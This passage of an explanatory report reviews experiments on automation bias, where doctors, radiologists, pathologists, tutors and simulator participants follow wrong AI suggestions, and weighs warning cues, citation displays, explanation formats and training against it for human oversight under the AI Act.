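The course did not solve the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost more points, the same number, or even fewer if the course made doctors more confident in the AI. Finding out would require an experiment that includes an untrained group. Doctors who complete 20 hours of AI training may also be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, which would make them unrepresentative of the profession.

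A hospital could still cite such a course as proof of "the necessary competence" under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, although no one could tell from the certificates how many wrong recommendations its doctors follow.

### A warning light beside the advice

The team's next trial added something to the screen instead of to the course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) posted it as a preprint in June 2026 under the title *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 doctors with AI training and gave them six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received three recommendations with planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues:

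- a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, so that doctors would expect some mistakes, and
- a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for this trial, each of the three models rates its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, for example, ratings of 95, 70 and 60 would average 75 and turn the light red. Ratings of 98, 95 and 92 would turn it orange, even though all three are above 90 percent.

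The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be substantial or barely large enough to justify the cues. The researchers tested both cues together, so either the light or the reminder alone may have produced the whole gain.

A light like this is a protective measure, which ranks above training in the risk control hierarchy. Together with the reminder, it helped doctors who had already been trained, which supports the ranking. But the trial did not compare the light with more training or test it on untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether an employer should buy the light or the training first.

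The earlier and later trials used different AI models and different groups of doctors, and nobody in the later one received six unaltered recommendations. Comparing 7.6 with 14.0 therefore doesn't show that the cues undid about half of the harm seen in the earlier trial. It is also unknown how far the doctors with the light still were from an error-free result.

The light may have performed better on the planted errors than it would on errors GPT-5.1 made itself. GPT-5.1 wrote the recommendations the doctors read and was also one of the three models that rated them, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has a fair chance of recognising a mistake that a researcher inserted into its answer, because it did not make that mistake itself. But it may well rate an answer highly when the mistake is its own, and models trained on similar material may also rate it highly. The light would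 then be orange or green in the cases where a doctor most needs a warning.

Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. As with the managers who only became more suspicious, whether a warning helps can depend on the share of wrong outputs. If the cues raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong but lowered them by 5 when it was right, because an orange light made some doctors abandon a correct diagnosis, the average gain in this trial would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. With only 5 percent of recommendations wrong, the same cues would lower the average score by almost 4 points. If the cues instead have no effect when the advice is right, the trial's result implies a gain of about 15 points when it is wrong, and the cues are useful at any error rate. Separate results for right and wrong recommendations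 would distinguish the two possibilities, but the preprint's abstract does not include them.

All three trials also took place in dedicated sessions, with written cases and no patients waiting, so they do not show whether a doctor on a crowded ward would have time to act on an orange light.

### When the sources make a wrong answer convincing

Users of AI are often advised to check its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when doctors do. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question, and displays the passages it based the answer on. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated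 whether each cited passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. With CORA's help, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This was a clear net gain, but both the benefit and the harm depended on what the doctors thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
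|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, the doctors almost always kept their own correct answer, but when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned the correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The study required them to judge every passage before they could continue, so they were not complacent. Chanda and colleagues think this happened because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer, and the doctors did not reliably tell the difference.

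The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and its estimate of 34.8 percent has a confidence interval of 17.2 to 52.6 percent. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomize which wrong answers came with convincing citations. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. In that case, the perceived support would reflect the doctor's doubt rather than cause the switch. No doctor saw CORA's answers without citations. Some of the overall gain may also come from thinking about each question twice.

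The study did not test AI training, but it suggests what doctors would need to practise in a course. Telling them to open the source would not have helped with the 15 decisions that went wrong, because reading the source was already part of the task. Exercises would need to mix passages that prove the answer with passages that are on the right topic but do not prove it, so that doctors learn to tell them apart instead of simply distrusting citations. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately, and the same material could be used to test such a course.

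## Radiologists and pathologists: whether professional experience protects against wrong AI suggestions

Unlike the doctors in the Pakistani trials, many radiologists who use AI software have not taken a course on AI. But they had read the same kind of image for years before the software arrived, and a hospital may assume that this experience is enough to check its output. Several experiments have tested that assumption by showing specialists wrong suggestions.

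### Wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

The radiologists used the BI-RADS scale, on which 1 means nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely cancer. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the true category. This is a strict measure, because some errors make little difference to the patient. In an example in *ESR Essentials*, a paper of the European Society of Breast Imaging, the clinic recalls women rated 3 or higher for more tests, so rating a 5 as a 4 would not change that decision.

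| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The study compared reading with wrong suggestions to reading with correct ones. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not made a comparison with reading without AI. The drop therefore includes the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice, as in the Pakistani trial with planted errors. Even so, the inexperienced radiologists did no better with wrong suggestions than if they had picked one of the five categories at random, and it is hard to believe they would have done so badly without AI.

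When the AI suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the accuracy of the three experience groups was within 3 points of each other, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

But the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions wrong, and all three groups departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. If the percentages in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about 38 percent of cases, the moderately experienced in 36 percent and the very experienced in 29 percent. The suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of cases, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions, by about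 one percentage point.

Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Errors in that direction lead to unnecessary tests, while a suggestion that is too low can make a radiologist miss a cancer.

The effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic. A radiologist who sees wrong suggestions in three cases out of ten has more reason to become suspicious than one who sees them rarely, so the experiment may understate the problem. But the researchers chose the errors, and a real system's mistakes might be easier to recognise.

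### Cancers that a real product missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and read them again with it six weeks later. In 14 of these cases, the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71 percent of those cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it.

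Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because the readers had recognised many of the same cancers six weeks earlier. (In a separate study from Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.)

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. In the cases where the software had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, takes this to mean that readers missed cancers because the screen reassured them and they searched less. But the gaze rate fell by only about 6 percent, while detections fell by almost half, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Telling readers to search the whole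 image would not help in those cases.

Searching less is not always harmful. An earlier eye-tracking study, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. Whether this habit helps or harms depends on whether the software has flagged the cancer.

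Another possible explanation for Taib and colleagues' result is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers found and the false alarms. In 14 other cases, the software had flagged healthy tissue, yet the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these with the software, compared with 21 percent alone. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of reading the cases again. The test set was also unusual, since 40 of the 60 women had cancer and the software was wrong in 28 cases.

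AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against showing more prompts, since reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the level of suspicion that triggers a prompt, which produces more prompts.

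### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied how much time participants had, which is something an employer controls. The study asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because the test can miss a mutation that matters for treatment if the sample has too few tumour cells. One common method requires at least 25 percent.

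The participants made estimates for 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, did so again with predictions from a working AI model. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent. In the 560 assessments with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all 560 assessments, but the AI could only mislead participants when its prediction was wrong and their first estimate was correct. The rate among those assessments must be higher. If there were 100 of them, for example, it would be 38 percent. Some participants would also have switched without AI, since people rarely give the same estimate twice, but no group repeated the task unaided to measure this.

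The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. The average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A laboratory that monitored only this average would miss that harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 occurring under the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates after those switches were less accurate under the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. The number of switches doesn't reflect the size of the errors, because a drop from 30 percent to 24 counts the same as a drop from 30 percent to 5.

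Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to greater reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 (the participant ignores the prediction) to 1 (the participant adopts it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. But that increase would only turn an error of 19.4 points into one of about 22, so it explains only part of the 8.4-point difference unless reliance rose more in these cases than on average. Chance may explain some of the rest. With only 19 switches in each condition, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points.

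The rise in reliance under time pressure is the firmer result, and it occurred in the same pathologists, with no change in their knowledge. An employer that checks only its pathologists' qualifications will not learn how far they follow the AI when they are in a hurry. The countdown was a crude imitation of real pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because pathologists usually have many cases to finish rather than a timer on each one.

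More experienced participants relied less on the AI, by 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale of experience. They relied less on good and bad predictions alike, so this does not show that they were better at telling the two apart. The mammography experiment is better evidence that experience helps with this, because its most experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions without losing accuracy on the right ones.

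### The Swedish screening trial

Although wrong AI suggestions can easily mislead specialists, the MASAI trial in Sweden found no sign that AI support made breast screening worse. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one radiologist read the others, about 90 percent of the total.

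Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
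| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI support.

Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, are the closest measure of what the radiologists and the AI missed together. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the result because the difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than the 20 percent limit its planners had set.

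The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have surfaced later or never caused symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

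It is still much stronger evidence about screening than an experiment with ten or 27 readers, and programmes elsewhere report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a rise in detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark, and rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany, though neither comparison was randomised. Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

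### How a good result can hide missed errors

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening. It did not report how often radiologists found cancers that the AI had missed, and its result could have been favourable even if they found few of them.

Suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening and that the AI flags 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Suppose also that readers find the missed ones at the rates in Taib and colleagues' study, 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The totals can then match MASAI's sensitivity in both groups:

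| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flags the cancer | 900 | 667 (74%) | 766 (85%) |
| The AI misses the cancer | 100 | 71 (71%) | 39 (39%) |
| All | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

With AI support, readers detect 99 more cancers in the first row and 32 fewer in the second. At these rates, AI support would reduce the total number detected only if the AI missed more than about a quarter of all cancers. The women in the second row would still be worse off than without AI support. If they mostly belonged to one group, the overall result would hide a serious problem for that group. Gommers and colleagues looked for such patterns and found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. It also held for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

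In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the *Ten Years* review, the AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard reading, with a ratio of 0.98. A programme could therefore match standard reading on detection even if its radiologists caught none of the cancers the AI missed.

Such cases are also too rare for radiologists to learn much from them. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 in 1,000 women had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round. If the AI misses a tenth of these, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year will see about four of the missed cancers in that time. A radiologist who overlooks one finds out only when the cancer is discovered, perhaps two years later, if at all. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a disease when it is less common. Radiologists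 may therefore be less alert in ordinary screening than in an experiment where two thirds of the women have cancer.

### Changing the explanation instead of the user

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed reducing automation bias by showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Only the second of these is training, while the first changes the display. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested another display change, which was how the AI's output is explained.

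Researchers gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each case combined a short description with at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers got the third format just by adding "and explain step-by-step" to the instruction "Diagnose the patient".

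Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95 percent interval 5.3 to 19.2). They did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those who saw a list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors, and the comparison with lists of options supports this. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list gave the same wrong answer in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound, compared with 30 percent for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the step-by-step answer identified a patient's melanoma of the eye, while the list of five options did not include it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking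 of other options. This casts doubt on the FDA's earlier view that doctors defer more readily to a single answer than to a list.

Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed it in 25 to 31 percent of cases when it was wrong, about as often as those who saw the reasoning, so this comparison does not show that the reasoning helped them reject wrong advice. The step-by-step format seems to have had an advantage because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice still favoured it. The formats were also wrong on partly different cases, so the rates at which radiologists followed wrong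 advice are not strictly comparable.

The experiment shows that a provider can improve specialists' decisions without training them, by adding a few words to a prompt. No group took a course, so the experiment does not show that this works better than training. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so even with the best format, they did not use all of its correct advice.

A department can also change when doctors see the AI's output. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading first, as the easiest protection against being swayed by the AI's answer. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research finding that diagnostic suggestions help most when doctors see them before forming their first hypotheses. Both may be right, since a doctor who is hard to sway will resist good advice as well as bad. The better order would then depend on how often the system is wrong.

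Pesapane also recommends that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the software or it changes their minds. After a year, the department would have a record of where the software fails on the department's own patients, which its radiologists could not have learned from reading mammograms without the software.

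## Experiments that compare trained with untrained users

None of the Pakistani trials had an untrained group. Long before ChatGPT, psychologists studying automated cockpits and control rooms compared groups with different training. They tried explaining automation bias to people and letting them experience the system's failures.

### Explaining automation bias

Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000) found that training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice problems the automation had missed. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

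Students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told the students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right, so a student who checked the gauges and map could catch every error.

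A first experiment, with 80 students, measured how much the aid helped and harmed performance. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (89 compared with 84) because the aid was usually right.

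In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, forming 96 crews. Each crew got one of three kinds of instruction before starting.

| What the researchers told the crew | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, and here are the two kinds of error that people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 (43%) |

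Crews that heard the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than crews that only knew they could check. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than crews that were only ordered to check. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, since both groups had the same orders, but the evidence for it is weaker. If each group had 32 crews, the averages and their spread give a rough 95 percent interval for this comparison of 0.2 more wrong instructions followed to 1.7 fewer. For the first comparison, the interval is 0.4 to 2.1 fewer.

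The order to check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify", which half of the crews saw beside every instruction. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will meet the AI Act's duty on automation bias by adding an on-screen prompt like this one.

The explanation did not help crews catch the events that the aid failed to announce. They missed an average of 1.9 of the six, regardless of what they had been told beforehand. This is likely because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, whereas catching an unannounced event requires them to keep scanning the gauges while steering. Similarly, a hiring manager who has learned about automation bias may take a second look at recordings the software flags but never open the others.

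The students began the test right after their instructions and a short practice session, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### Practising with a system that fails

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers then measured how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though still not always enough. People who checked little were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, so the extra checking should prevent some errors. However, that link is a correlation and does not prove that the training prevented any.

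*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion experiment from the same year by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, provides more evidence about errors. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid that raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds.

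The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. The analysis included only 23 students, so the gap amounts to about six people, but it is too large to attribute easily to chance.

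When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared (22 percent compared with 18). The students who had only been warned had by then experienced one failure themselves, and that seems to have been enough. The training gave the other group that experience in practice, where a missed fault had no consequences. This matters more in jobs where people rarely find out about their mistakes. An operator discovers a missed fault when the readings go out of range, but a hiring manager who turns away a good applicant will probably never hear of it and so won't learn from it.

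For the last fault, the aid correctly raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure the students had not practised. Seventy-four percent of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had practised with missed alarms had learned to watch for them but still trusted the aid's diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also describe an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely while the aid was silent.

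*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis protects people against the next. The participants were 88 engineering students, who used a version of the same spacecraft simulation after passing a test of finding faults by themselves. As before, everyone was told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, while for the rest it was right until the last fault.

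The aid misdiagnosed that last fault for every student. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4 percent), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5 percent). Seeing an earlier failure seems to have protected students by making them check slightly more thoroughly. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure looked up 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92 percent for the others, and did not take significantly longer.

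An employer could copy this by putting an old case with a known error into the first hour of a shift. It is hard to say how often it would have to do so. The final fault came after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, at most about two hours after the first failure. Among the students who had met that failure, none of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses, and 2 of 22 did after 20. The difference might be the first sign that the effect fades, or it might be chance.

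One later experiment left a week between training and test. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, which fits the earlier finding that people learn about the kind of failure they have seen. The differences in trust created by the training disappeared during the three-hour test, but everyone encountered failures in that test, so this does not necessarily mean that people had forgotten their training.

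Managers who use the hiring system should practise with more than one kind of error. A manager who has learned to spot garbled transcripts may still accept a score that is too low because the applicant gave a good answer of a kind that was rare among the 1,000 earlier applicants.

### Comparing the kinds of training

Most organisations would probably start with simpler training than a simulator, such as a lecture. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The 185 students in the sample ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26.

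Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. Every student had heard the lecture, so the study cannot show whether the lecture helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such teaching with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion, which is sensible, but their study did not compare that combination with anything else.

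| Training | Comparison | When the test took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to check everything (Skitka) | Students who knew they could check | Right after training | No significant effect |
| The same order, plus an explanation of automation bias (Skitka) | Students who knew they could check | Right after training | A third fewer wrong instructions followed, no effect on unannounced events |
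| Practice with missed faults, with feedback (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) | Warning only | In the same session | 18% overlooked the first missed fault instead of 80%, no effect on wrong diagnoses |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start of work (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Warning only | Up to about two hours later | 4.5% followed a wrong diagnosis instead of 20.4% |
| Lecture on AI's abilities and limits (Hayden and colleagues) | None | After the lecture | Effect of the lecture unknown |

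The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks and measures differ. In both spacecraft experiments, the comparison group had received a clear warning, roughly what a paragraph in the instructions for use would provide. Practice with failures still added a good deal beyond that warning.

None of these experiments repeated the training after a few weeks or months, so they offer no guidance on refresher courses. The training also did not cover where the aid tended to fail. In Skitka's first experiment there was no pattern to teach, because the researchers had spread the wrong instructions evenly over the types of event. Commercial systems usually fail more often under particular conditions, such as poor sound in the hiring example, and a course can name those conditions.

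More seriously, Skitka does not report whether the crews that heard the explanation also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions, and the two spacecraft experiments did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Without these figures, nobody can calculate whether the training reduced the total number of errors. Suppose the explanation works as well on hiring managers as it did on the student crews, and they follow 43 percent of wrong scores instead of 64 percent. If 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong, the managers would correct about 10 more. But if they also became more suspicious and wrongly changed an extra 1.1 percent of the 950 correct scores, they would add about 10 errors and cancel the gain.

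This danger was probably small in the simulators, because students could check an instruction against the gauges and see definitively whether it was correct. A hiring manager who listens to a recording has to make a judgement, and a suspicious manager can find fault with a sound score.

Both the explanation and the experience of failure reduced the number of people or crews who followed bad advice, but neither eliminated automation bias. The best-instructed crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and two students accepted the next wrong diagnosis even after experiencing a failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results are consistent with that statement if "prevented" means "eliminated", but they contradict it if it is taken to mean that training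 makes no difference.

According to the review, people cannot overcome complacency "with simple practice". This is easier to accept, because practice with an aid that is always right, as in most product demonstrations, only teaches people that checking is a waste of time.

### Tutors compared with lay people

Prior expertise is different from training, though the two are easy to confuse when an employer lists its staff's qualifications. Experiments on AI advice seldom compare experts with other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices.

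Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online recruitment site. Participants read a tutor's response to a student who had just solved a maths problem, then judged whether it was effective praise, which should acknowledge effort rather than talent. Everybody first worked through the same short module on praise, so the experiment cannot show whether the module helped. In some rounds, participants also saw a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers chose the items so that this verdict was right in 16 of 20 cases.

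| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI's verdict was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors on the same kind of item without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors when the AI's verdict was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Errors on the same kind of item without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Correct overall with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Correct overall without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the figures in the first row over-reliance, but people got about half of those items wrong even without AI. The AI's verdicts influenced tutors less than lay participants, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Wrong verdicts raised the error rate by roughly 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay participants. Correct verdicts lowered it by fewer than 5 points for tutors and 9 for lay participants.

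Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' resistance did not make them more accurate overall than the lay participants. It would have done so only if the AI had been wrong in more than about 43 percent of cases, assuming that neither group changed its behaviour. The AI alone was right in 80 percent of cases, more often than either group.

The tutors' expertise at this task is also doubtful. Without AI, they scored no higher than the lay participants, so the difference between the groups may have been the tutors' confidence in their own judgement. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39. The experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study similarly relied less on predictions, whether good or bad.

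Adding a written reason to the AI's verdict changed the tutors' error rates about as much as their expertise had. Their error rate on items with wrong verdicts rose from 66 to 75 percent, close to that of lay participants who saw only the verdict. It fell from 20.6 to 15.6 percent on items with right verdicts.

### Why people who know better still do not check

The students in Skitka's first experiment underrated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they guessed that about 82 percent of its instructions had been correct, although the true figure was 94 percent. They already believed that the aid made mistakes, so a lecture on the fallibility of computers would not have told them anything new. Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility.

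They lacked spare attention, because each look at the gauges took their eyes off the target. Raees and Papangelis describe how people judge whether mental effort is worthwhile. People are more careful when they might send an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may simply accept a language model's output if a task demands more time or thought than they have available.

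A simple inequality makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the error, L the overseer's own loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of a check, in the same units as L. Checking is worthwhile for the overseer only if

p × q × L > c

Training mostly raises q. It may also correct a mistaken belief about p, but it doesn't change c or L, and L is small in many jobs. For example, if a good applicant is rejected, the applicant bears most of the loss, while the manager does all the listening.

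In the hiring example, one check takes 20 minutes, 5 percent of the scores are wrong, and the manager notices 60 percent of the errors. The manager therefore has to listen for about 11 hours to correct one error (20 minutes divided by 0.05 × 0.6). A course that raises the catch rate to 80 percent reduces this to a little over 8 hours, which would persuade few managers. If the course instead teaches them that 30 percent of the scores are wrong when the sound is poor, and they check only those recordings, each correction takes less than 2 hours. Learning where a system fails can therefore change managers' behaviour even if they get no better at judging interviews, because each correction takes less time.

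Making checking easier is a job for the provider or the employer. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The researchers told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. The students mostly went with the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. They already had both pieces of evidence in front of them, so checking took no extra effort. Skitka infers that the errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to look. Decisions on paper are easier than decisions in a cockpit, but the inference supports putting the recording, or the relevant ten seconds of it, beside the score.

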